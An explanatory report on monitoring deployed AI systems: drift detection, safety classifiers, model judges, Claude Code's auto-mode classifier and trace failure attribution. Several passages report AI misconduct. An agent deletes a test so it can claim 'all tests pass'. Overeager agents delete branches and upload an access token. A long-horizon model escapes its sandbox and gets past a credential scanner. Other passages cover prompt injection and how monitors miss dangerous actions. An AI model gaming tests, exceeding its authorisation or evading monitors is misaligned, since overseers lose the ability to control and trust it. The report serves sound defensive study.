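|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1,000 a second | 1,000 a day |
| Observations between false alarms, γ | 1 billion | About 11,600 |
| ln γ | 20.7 | 9.4 |
| Delay in observations | About 5,300 | About 2,400 |
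| Delay in time | About 5 seconds | About 2.4 days |

Detection from labels takes fewer observations because the same 11.6 days contain far fewer chances for a false alarm. But labels arrive so slowly that detection takes tens of thousands of times as long. If the service produces 1,000 outputs a second, the doubled error rate causes about 50 extra errors in five seconds and about 2 million in 2.4 days. The 2.4-day figure holds only if people can label an output on the day it appears. If they must wait 30 days for a cardholder's dispute, the alarm comes after more than a month.

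Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Cutting them to a tenth adds ln 10 / D, or about 590 observations, which is 0.6 seconds for the automatic stream and 0.6 days for the labels. The size of the fault affects the delay far more. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 10%, D would be 0.14, and the delay would shrink to about 140 automatic verdicts or 65 labels. The fault would then show up in the labels in less than two hours.

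The formula is a first-order approximation, which Veeravalli and Banerjee define to mean that the ratio between the rule's delay and the best possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. When some false alarms are allowed, there can be a considerable gap. They compared a delay formula for a related rule with simulations. When the probability of a false alarm was about 12%, the formula gave a delay of 10.3 observations and the simulation gave 6.9. When the probability was about 6 in a million, the formula gave 30.2 and the simulation gave 27.6.

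In the example of the doubled error rate, the approximation is cautious. A threshold of ln γ guarantees that false alarms are no more frequent than the operator allows, but a closer calculation suggests that they would be about 450 times rarer than that limit. An engineer who lowered the threshold until false alarms came at the permitted rate would detect the rise after roughly 3,600 automatic verdicts (3.6 seconds) or 700 labels (0.7 days), so the automatic stream would still be far faster.

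### What the delay formula leaves out

The calculation treats the automatic verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that a classifier catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct outputs. When the true error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the share of flagged outputs rises only from 2.48% to 2.96%. D falls to about 0.00045 and the delay grows to 46 seconds. An unreliable classifier can therefore be a fast monitor, as long as its error rates stay constant. If it never flags the new kind of error, the share of flagged outputs doesn't rise and the new errors don't trigger the alarm. Human labels are slower but can reveal such errors, which is a reason to collect these labels even when automatic verdicts are plentiful.

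To use the rule, an engineer must also guess the size of the fault. With steps chosen for a rise to 2%, the total climbs on average only if the error rate exceeds about 1.44%. If the rate rose to 1.3% and stayed there, the average step would still be negative, and any alarm would be largely due to chance. To detect a rise that small, the engineer can run a second CUSUM with smaller steps, but it would take longer to raise an alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee also discuss rules for cases where the distribution after the change is partly unknown.

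The basic theory also assumes that observations are independent and that the error rate is constant until the change. Neither is quite true of a live service. If one user sends the same awkward request ten times and gets ten wrong answers, the errors are really one piece of evidence, but they raise the total by 6.9, a third of the way to the threshold in the automatic example. An error rate that normally drifts up to 1.5% every afternoon would cause far more false alarms than the formula predicts. Engineers can compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days, or count each user only once. Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, but it needs a model of how the observations depend on each other.

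### Recent methods that need few labels

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 address different parts of the problem: avoiding alarms at harmless shifts, providing guarantees that hold over an unlimited period, and working with few labels.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues that earlier methods can detect shifts from unlabelled data but are prone to false alarms when a shift does not make predictions worse. The paper's method, D3M, generates many variants of the model that are all consistent with the training data and measures how much they disagree. The variants tend to agree unless the training data leave the answer open, in which case the original model is also more likely to be wrong.

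In the holiday example, variants of a fraud model trained on plenty of foreign payments would agree about such payments, so D3M should stay silent while a PSI monitor raises an alarm. D3M provably resists alarms under harmless shifts. It also avoids retraining the deployed model, which would be expensive for a large one. But D3M has no labels, so it can't detect the domestic fraud in the earlier example, where the payments look the same as before and the variants agree about them as much as before.

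*WATCH* (2025) uses a martingale, which here works like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler starts with €1. The method ranks each new case against earlier ones by how unusual it is, and the gambler bets on the rank. As long as the data keep the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, so no strategy makes money on average. The probability that the fortune reaches €100 is then at most 1%, however long the game lasts. If it does reach €100, the monitor raises an alarm.

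A CUSUM monitor that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm, and the operator chooses only the average time between false alarms. A martingale instead limits the chance of ever giving one. It may respond more slowly, because it can lose most of its starting value during a long quiet period and must regain it after the change.

A standard martingale of this type would also react to the holiday payments. *WATCH* therefore gives earlier cases different weights, so that the comparison matches the current mix of cases. If foreign payments become four times as common, for instance, each earlier foreign payment counts for more. The method adapts to mild shifts in the inputs and raises an alarm at harmful ones. It also distinguishes a change in the relation between inputs and answers from the arrival of inputs unlike any seen before. These two problems have different remedies, but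 the monitor needs the correct answers to tell them apart, so for card fraud it would have to wait for disputes.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels. It points out that methods that use no labels need assumptions about calibration before they can guarantee a false alarm rate, and that they typically need many samples to detect anything reliably. Its method, PPRM, combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which are predictions that stand in for the missing answers. It uses the true labels to correct the bias of the synthetic ones.

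An illustrative calculation shows the principle. A second model examines 100,000 outputs and marks 1.2% as errors. People label a random sample of 1,000 of the outputs and find 20 errors, or 2.0%. The second model marked 13 of those 20 and nothing else in the sample, or 1.3%, so it understates the error rate by 0.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

1.2% + (2.0% − 1.3%) = 1.9%.

The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.27 points, which would take around 2,800 human labels to match without the second model. The number of labels saved depends on how often the second model agrees with people. If its marks were no better than chance, the correction would add noise, and the operator would do better to use the human labels alone.

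The sample must also be random. If people label only the payments the system flagged, the labels contain no information about errors among the payments it let through. Many companies have labels like this because staff spend their time on suspicious cases.

Of these methods, PPRM seems the most useful for an operator who fears a change like the new domestic fraud, because its true labels can reveal a change that leaves no trace in the inputs. However, it will not do so within five seconds. D3M can respond sooner, but only to failures that show in the inputs, so an operator could sensibly run both. The field has not settled on a standard approach. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still listed drift detection among the challenges of monitoring, and described validated methods and best practices as nascent.

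### False alarms from many metrics

So far each calculation has involved one metric, but a large service has thousands. At the ten false alarms a day of the earlier example with 1,000 metrics, and with one real fault a month, the engineer on duty faces about 300 false alarms for each real one. Even 100 independent metrics, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, would give at least one on

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

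of days.

The simplest remedy is to divide the total allowance of false alarms among the metrics. If 1,000 metrics together may give one false alarm in ten days, each may give one in 10,000 days. This works whether or not the metrics are related to one another, but it lengthens the delay before detection. By the delay formula, making false alarms on each metric 1,000 times rarer adds ln 1,000 / D observations, which is about 1,800 for an error rate that doubles from 1% to 2%. The delay grows from about 5 seconds to 7 if each metric gets 1,000 verdicts a second, or from 2.4 days to 4.2 if each gets 1,000 labels a day.

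Detection is harder when each metric covers only part of the traffic. Suppose a service sends its 1,000 outputs a second through 1,000 combinations of model, chip and software version, and the error rate doubles in one of them. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.001%. For a rise that small, the formula gives a delay of about 4 billion outputs, which is longer than the billion allowed between false alarms, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a failure.

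If each combination has its own monitor, each monitor receives one output a second. If the monitors share an allowance of one false alarm per million seconds, the monitor for the faulty combination raises an alarm after about 5,300 outputs, or 88 minutes. That is slow compared with five seconds, but it catches a fault that the overall average would hide and shows which combination is faulty. If 1,000 human labels a day were spread over 1,000 combinations, each would get one label a day, and detection would take more than six years.

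Operators can also accept more false alarms when there are more real ones. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of alarms that are false. With a limit of 10%, an engineer who receives 20 alarms on a bad day can expect no more than about two of them to be false. These methods suit a nightly check of many metrics better than a monitor that runs every second, because they compare the strength of all the possible alarms before raising any.

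Real faults also cause too many alarms. When the lookup in the payment system fails, the share of missing values jumps, the PSI of several features rises, the scores shift and the share of blocked payments changes. An engineer might receive 50 correct alarms about one broken lookup and have to work out that they share a cause. Leest and colleagues note that practitioners often do this by hand, matching error flags across systems and contacting the teams that supply the data. A map of which data operations depend on which would let software group the alarms and put the one furthest upstream first. Only two of the seven focus groups recorded such a map.

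More metrics are of little use to a team that can't follow up its existing alarms. Leest and colleagues classed the teams in four of the seven sessions as early-stage, meaning they relied mainly on manual work and rarely acted on the basic tracking they had.

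## How are generated text and agent actions checked while the system runs?

Software can compare a fraud model's scores today with last week's because they are numbers, but generated text is harder to compare. "Your refund will arrive within 5 days" and "Expect the money by Friday" may both be right, while "Your refund will arrive within 50 days" is wrong because of one extra character. A monitor that tracks the length or alphabet of answers would detect Thai characters in an English reply, but not the extra zero. A person or another model has to check the sentence against the company's refund policy to catch that error.

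Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. Naveed and colleagues point out that their operators need to assess the lookup and the writing separately. Otherwise, operators can't tell whether a poor answer came from a missing document, an irrelevant one, or a misreading of the right one.

An agent's final answer can be correct even if the agent did something wrong along the way. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. Its final message, "all tests pass", is true, and the deletion appears only in the trace. Naveed and colleagues add that checking only the final answer can miss loops, unnecessary tool calls and half-finished tasks. Agents also need inline checks more often than chatbots do, because some of their actions, such as deleting a database, may be irreversible.

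### Rules and safety classifiers

The check that needs the least computation is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any answer containing a payment card number. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others with a simple formula, so software can test whether a 16-digit number could belong to a card. One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this test, so the rule will sometimes block an answer that contains an order number instead.

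Rules work better for checking actions than for checking text. An action has a fixed format, so software can identify the tool and the file it would change. But a list of forbidden words cannot reliably distinguish a request for help with poisoning someone from a question about which houseplants are poisonous to cats.

For text, operators often use a safety classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful text from harmless text. Researchers usually grade these classifiers with the F1 score,

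F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision P is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall R is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, compared classifiers on six collections of chatbot answers. The strongest of those that read the complete answer averaged 83.6 out of 100.

As with Stripe's fraud checks, precision depends on how common harm is, so an F1 score from a test doesn't carry over to production. Suppose a classifier has 82% precision and 82% recall on a test in which half of the answers are harmful. It therefore flags 18% of the harmless answers. At that rate, if only one answer in 1,000 were harmful in production, it would raise about 220 false alarms for each harmful answer it caught. Test collections contain many borderline cases, so the false positive rate on everyday conversations is probably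 much lower than 18%, but an operator has to measure it on its own traffic.

### Checking an answer as it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it. If a classifier needs the complete text, the operator must either hold back the whole answer or show unchecked text. Holding back a 500-token answer generated at 10 ms per token would keep the user waiting for five seconds.

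A streaming classifier rechecks a chatbot's unfinished answer after each new token. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that runs alongside the chatbot, counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a threshold. To train it, the researchers built a set of 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every token.

Labels this detailed are expensive. Kavumba and colleagues avoid them by training their classifier, StreamGuard, to forecast how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. For each unfinished answer, four language models each wrote four continuations. An existing safety classifier scored the 16 results from 0 to 1, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average. An innocuous opening such as "The" gets a low average, even if the answer it came from later turned harmful. In use, StreamGuard predicts the average without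 generating any continuations. But because it learned from another classifier's scores, it has probably also learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

The researchers tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. The largest version stopped 92.6% of the answers on time, meaning by the end of that sentence. It stopped another 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. This definition of "on time" is lenient, since a user could already have read most of the sentence. On a separate set of harmless answers worded like harmful ones, the false positive rate was 4.5%. A version trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average stopped 95.1% on time, but its false positive rate rose to 6.8%.

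The streaming classifiers in the study took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision. Based on the ratios that Kavumba and colleagues report, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters took about 10 ms per token and one with 70 billion took about 100 ms, so a decision would normally be ready before the next token appeared. Streaming also reduced accuracy only slightly. StreamGuard's average F1 score on the six collections was 81.9, less than two points below that of the best classifier that read complete answers.

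Judging an answer hundreds of times creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would set one off with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Requiring two unsafe decisions in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues did, would cut this to about 0.05% if errors were independent. The real reduction is smaller because neighbouring decisions are based on almost the same text, so errors tend to repeat from one decision to the next.

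### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that receives an output and written criteria and returns a verdict. An operator can change what it checks for by rewriting the criteria, without collecting new training data. The criteria can cover subtle matters, such as whether an answer follows from a document. Running the judge adds delay and cost.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra assessed whether a model's explanations of persuasive images were well grounded. Each verdict took about two seconds and cost about $0.017. Human evaluation would have cost about $0.60 per explanation, assuming three raters each spent a minute at $12 an hour. Even with the AI judge, checking every output of a service that produces 1,000 a second would cost almost $1.5 million a day. At that price, most operators could afford to judge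 only a sample.

Smaller judges cost much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, lower-priced language models and two "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each without writing any text. Each model made the same 5,003 judgements, for which human labels were known. The table compares one decision model, Jev, with the language models. The last two columns show how often each judge matched the human label on yes-or-no criteria for health advice (HealthBench) and on graded ratings of an assistant's replies (HelpSteer2).

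| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Time for all verdicts | HealthBench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.013 | 29 seconds | 77.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | 14 minutes | 70.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.83 | 105 minutes | 76.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.09 | 16 minutes | 79.6% | 54.6% |

The times are for a whole batch with several requests running at once, so they don't show how long a single verdict takes. The accuracy figures suggest that an operator should compare any judge with a trivial alternative, such as giving the same rating every time. On HelpSteer2, that would have matched the human label in 60.0% of cases, more than any judge in the table. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, did slightly better, at 63.1%.

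Percentages can also flatter a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two raters agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be only 0.5.

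How closely a language model's judgments match people's varies widely with the question. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites an experiment in which kappa between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, whose answers were graded from 0 to 2 by both people and GPT-5.4. Kappa was 0.40 for groundedness, meaning whether an answer rests on the retrieved text, and 0.14 for correctness. GPT-5.4 also gave higher grades for correctness, averaging 1.44 against 1.24 from people. The average grades for groundedness were almost identical (1.67 and 1.63), even though agreement on individual answers was only moderate. A judge like this might track the average quality of a service reasonably well but would be a poor basis for blocking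 particular answers.

AI judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a judge with the reference answer matched the human verdict on 278 of 300 items, or 92.7%. Operators rarely have a reference answer for a live request, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate judges are in monitoring.

The direction of a judge's errors also matters. The GPT-6 Astra judge accepted 247 explanations, of which most human raters accepted 238 (96.4%), but it also rejected 33 that people accepted. An operator could fairly safely let through the explanations this judge accepts, but would need a second opinion on those it rejects.

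A second model may not provide an independent opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev made with the most confidence and found that 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated them. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. They also simulated a cascade, in which Jev keeps the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, a cascade beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. It does save money, because the expensive language model handles fewer cases.

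### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and many eventually stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that can make these decisions instead, using rules and a two-stage model judge.

The company designed the feature around incidents from its own log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager", because the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

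| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching text, and actions the user has specifically allowed | A fixed list |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | None beforehand, because the user can review the edits in version control |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents, and changes to files elsewhere | The classifier |

Some users have standing permissions broad enough to let any program run. Auto mode suspends the ones it detects, because otherwise tier 1 would approve the most dangerous commands without sending them to the classifier.

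The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose instructions include more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code and bypassing review. The instructions also list exceptions and explain how to tell what the user has authorised. For example, "can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a change. The user can add trusted servers and further rules.

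For each action in tier 3, Sonnet is first instructed to lean towards blocking and to answer with a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict. The two stages differ only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse almost all of the computation. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs. Anthropic does not publish the delay or cost of either stage.

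The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results the tools return. An agent could otherwise sway the classifier by explaining that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it. Tool results may contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. A separate probe scans the results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

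Anthropic also tested showing the classifier different information. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at recognising overeager actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The chosen arrangement leaves out the agent's messages and the tool results, so if an agent cancels job 123, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a database query or the agent made it up.

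When an agent delegates work to a subagent, the instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks each task at delegation, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the agent.

### What the test results mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

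| | False positives, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch dangerous ones the filter missed. It released about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

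The miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small. Nine misses out of 52 is 17.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs, but the company does not explain it.

The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. The false-positive sample is large, but all the calls came from employees of one AI company, and it is unclear how many of the calls reached tier 3.

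Even with these error rates, most blocks would be false alarms. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, an assumed figure, since Anthropic doesn't publish a real one. A million actions then include 100 dangerous ones, and the two versions of the classifier would perform as follows:

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
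|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

In general, if a share π of actions is dangerous, and the classifier catches a share r of them and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of blocks that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The result depends far more on π than on the uncertain miss rate. The share stays close to 2% for any miss rate between 9% and 30%, but it would be 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous.

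A low share is tolerable when a false block does little harm. In a session of 500 actions, the full classifier would wrongly block about two, and the agent would usually need one retry for each. The fast filter alone would wrongly block more than 40, which would make long tasks impractical. The reasoning stage loses about ten correct blocks per million actions but avoids 81,000 false ones. That is a reasonable trade for ordinary programming, but a bad one if a single miss could destroy a company's only copy of its data. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

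### Harm spread over many steps

Auto mode's classifier receives earlier tool calls as input, but it still allows or blocks one action at a time. Some harm results only from many actions combined. Suppose a customer service agent is allowed to look up any customer's record. Each lookup is routine, but after 50,000 of them the agent has copied most of the customer database. A check that tests only whether each lookup is allowed will approve them all.

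Persistent agents also get more chances to pass a check that is fallible. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%.

A real agent's attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks one version of an action will often block similar versions, but the agent can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

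OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes both problems in a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During a test, its operators told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to submit there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and the model got past the scanner. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

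The company paused internal access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. It does not report the number of tasks, the miss rate or the false positive rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour when the tasks were replayed. OpenAI also reports that it has seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since it restored access.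 This is weak evidence, because people might also miss a circumvention that the monitor missed.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences suggest different views of how much a monitor should read. In the credential case, the model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was working around the scanner, so a monitor that read them would have had direct evidence of intent. Auto mode, by contrast, withholds such text from its classifier so that an agent can't persuade it to allow an action. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. An operator with the resources for both could run them separately, so that persuasive reasoning can't influence the check on actions.

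A trajectory monitor is most useful if it can raise an alarm before the task ends. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods predict from a partial trace that an agent will fail. The measure was AUC, the probability that a method gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The best average was 0.82 on 376 programming runs but only 0.65 on 660 customer service runs. A failed task does not necessarily involve harmful actions, so these results are only indirect evidence about safety monitors.

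### Finding the faulty step

After an alarm, an engineer has to find the step where the run went wrong, which may be long before the problem became visible. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that recorded a hotel's nightly price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget, but not the hotel price. An engineer who started from the final budget would have to trace the error back to step 73.

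Several research groups have built tools that identify the faulty step in a failed trace. One of the newest, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns from labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording, and takes about 9 ms per trace on an ordinary processor. The table shows how often such tools identified exactly the right step. Injected failures are errors that researchers deliberately caused at a known step, while natural failures are errors that the agent made by itself and people located afterwards.

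| Benchmark | Failures | Exact step found | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 injected | 90.9% (RecordRoute) | Always naming the last step: 49.4% |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | 45.2% (best method in CatchBench), 37.5% (RecordRoute) | Always naming the first step: 15.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27.1% (RecordRoute) | Always naming the middle step: 8.7% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 natural | 24.1% (RCTA, the researchers' own method) | Two human annotators agree: 40.3% |

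The high score on injected failures is misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads the agent's reasoning one step at a time and can't compare steps. It found the injected error in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems, so the injected text must be recognisable by itself. In one of these systems, the injection method also left no reasoning after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, scored 56% to 59% on the original runs.

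Xu and Gao compared injected and natural errors on another benchmark, AFTraj. A classifier that read only the words of the current step found 66% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. A company that chose between these tools based on injected errors would therefore pick the worse one for real failures. However, the two sets of errors also came from different kinds of tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

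RecordRoute also depends on training data from similar systems. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent software they had left out of the training data, its accuracy on Who&When Pro fell to 49.0%, about the same as always naming the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the same rule was right in 88% and 96% of cases on two sets of failed customer service runs, many of which consisted of a single action.

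General-purpose language models often miss the faulty step when they simply read the trace in order. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged one step after another and found the faulty one in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the test set. Removing irrelevant steps first helps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this kind of filtering raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.6 points, and the best combination of methods reached 50.0%.

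LongRCA Bench is the hardest of the four benchmarks in the table and probably the closest to long-running agents in production. Its runs average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the original error. The 24.1% comes from a fast model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger one might do better. Zhang and colleagues compared five models, but only on a subset of 200 runs. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which step contains the original error. When pairs of trained annotators independently examined the same run, 38% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart, and experts had to settle the disagreements. A tool's answer may therefore sometimes be defensible even when it differs from the official one.

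A shortlist of suspect steps may be more useful to an engineer than a single answer. On CatchBench, where runs average about nine steps, RecordRoute's top three suggestions included the faulty step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for three random steps. On the long runs of LongRCA Bench, an engineer who read five steps on either side of the step RCTA predicted would find the original error in only 37% of cases.

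## How much output can people review, and how quickly?

Automatic checks leave some work to people, such as labelling a sample of outputs, answering an escalation or reading the steps around a suspected error. Reviewers miss some errors, but even if they never made a mistake, their number and speed would limit how much of a real-time system they could oversee.

### Reading everything

If a service produces a million outputs a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the work comes to

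1,000,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 8,333 hours

a day. A reviewer with six productive hours per shift can check 720 outputs, so the service needs about 1,390 reviewers on duty every day. If each of them works five days a week, it has to employ about 1,940. A service that produces 1,000 outputs a second would need 120,000 on duty.

Thirty seconds may be enough to review a short chatbot answer, but agents leave much longer records. The average run in LongRCA Bench has 156 steps. At five seconds a step, a reviewer would take 13 minutes to read it and would finish fewer than 30 such runs a day.

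### Reading a sample

Most operators can afford to review only a sample. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, the chance that a random sample of n outputs contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a fault in one of 10,000 outputs, 1,000 reviews give a chance of less than 10%. To raise the chance to 95%, reviewers need to read about 3/p outputs:

| Frequency of the fault | Reviews for a 95% chance | Hours at 30 seconds each |
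|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 25,000 |

By the same formula, if a random sample of 30,000 outputs contains no example of a fault, an operator can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about one output in 10,000.

The number of reviews needed to find a fault of a given frequency doesn't depend on the size of the service, but at a larger service the fault affects more outputs before reviewers find it. A team of 14 that reads about 10,000 outputs a day takes three days to read 30,000. In that time, a fault that occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs affects 300 outputs at a service that produces a million a day, and about 26,000 at one that produces 1,000 a second.

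Short-lived faults are harder to find. If the same team spreads its 10,000 reviews evenly over the day, it reads about 420 outputs from each hour. A fault that affects one in 10,000 outputs and lasts only an hour has about a 4% chance of appearing in that hour's sample. Reviewers can improve these odds if they have a good way to select outputs that are more likely to be faulty.

### Harm during the delay

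The number of harmful outputs that get through before someone stops a fault is

request rate × failure share × (detection delay + response time).

If 0.5% of outputs are harmful, a service handling 1,000 requests a second produces five harmful outputs a second. About 9,000 get through if detection and response together take 30 minutes, compared with 50 if they take ten seconds.

Because the two delays add up, shortening the smaller one achieves little. Suppose an automatic monitor detects the fault in five seconds and the engineer on duty needs 15 minutes to read the alarm, find the cause and switch the feature off. About 4,500 harmful outputs get through. Cutting the detection time to one second would prevent 20 of them, while cutting the engineer's time to five minutes would prevent 3,000. A person can hardly respond to an unfamiliar alarm within ten seconds, so a limit that short generally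 requires an automatic response.

The formula assumes that the failure share stays constant. When a fault grows, as Anthropic's routing fault did, estimating the harm requires adding it up hour by hour.

### Why cases wait

When an automatic check escalates a case, the delay also includes the time the case spends waiting for a free reviewer. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

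u / (1 − u) × average review time.

With 30-second reviews, a case waits an average of 2 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 9.5 minutes at 95%, and almost 50 minutes at 99%. Cases sometimes arrive close together by chance, and the reviewer can clear the backlog only in time that would otherwise be idle, which is 12 minutes an hour at 80% but only three at 95%.

Sharing one queue among many reviewers greatly shortens the wait, because someone is usually about to finish. If 20 people share a queue and each is busy 95% of the time, the standard formula for several reviewers gives an average wait of about 23 seconds. So a large review team can run close to full capacity on an ordinary day.

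Both formulas assume that cases arrive independently, but a single fault often causes many escalations at once. If the payment system's lookup fails, every payment reaches the model with the same empty field, and a check that escalates unusual payments may escalate thousands of them within minutes.

Suppose the 20 reviewers can handle 40 cases a minute and normally receive 38. A fault doubles the load to 76 cases a minute for half an hour. The backlog grows by 36 cases a minute and reaches 1,080, at which point a new case waits 27 minutes. After the fault ends, the team can reduce the backlog by only two cases a minute, so clearing it takes nine hours. With 30 reviewers, the backlog would peak at 480 and clear 22 minutes after the fault ended, but on a normal day the reviewers would be idle for more than a third of their time.

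### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

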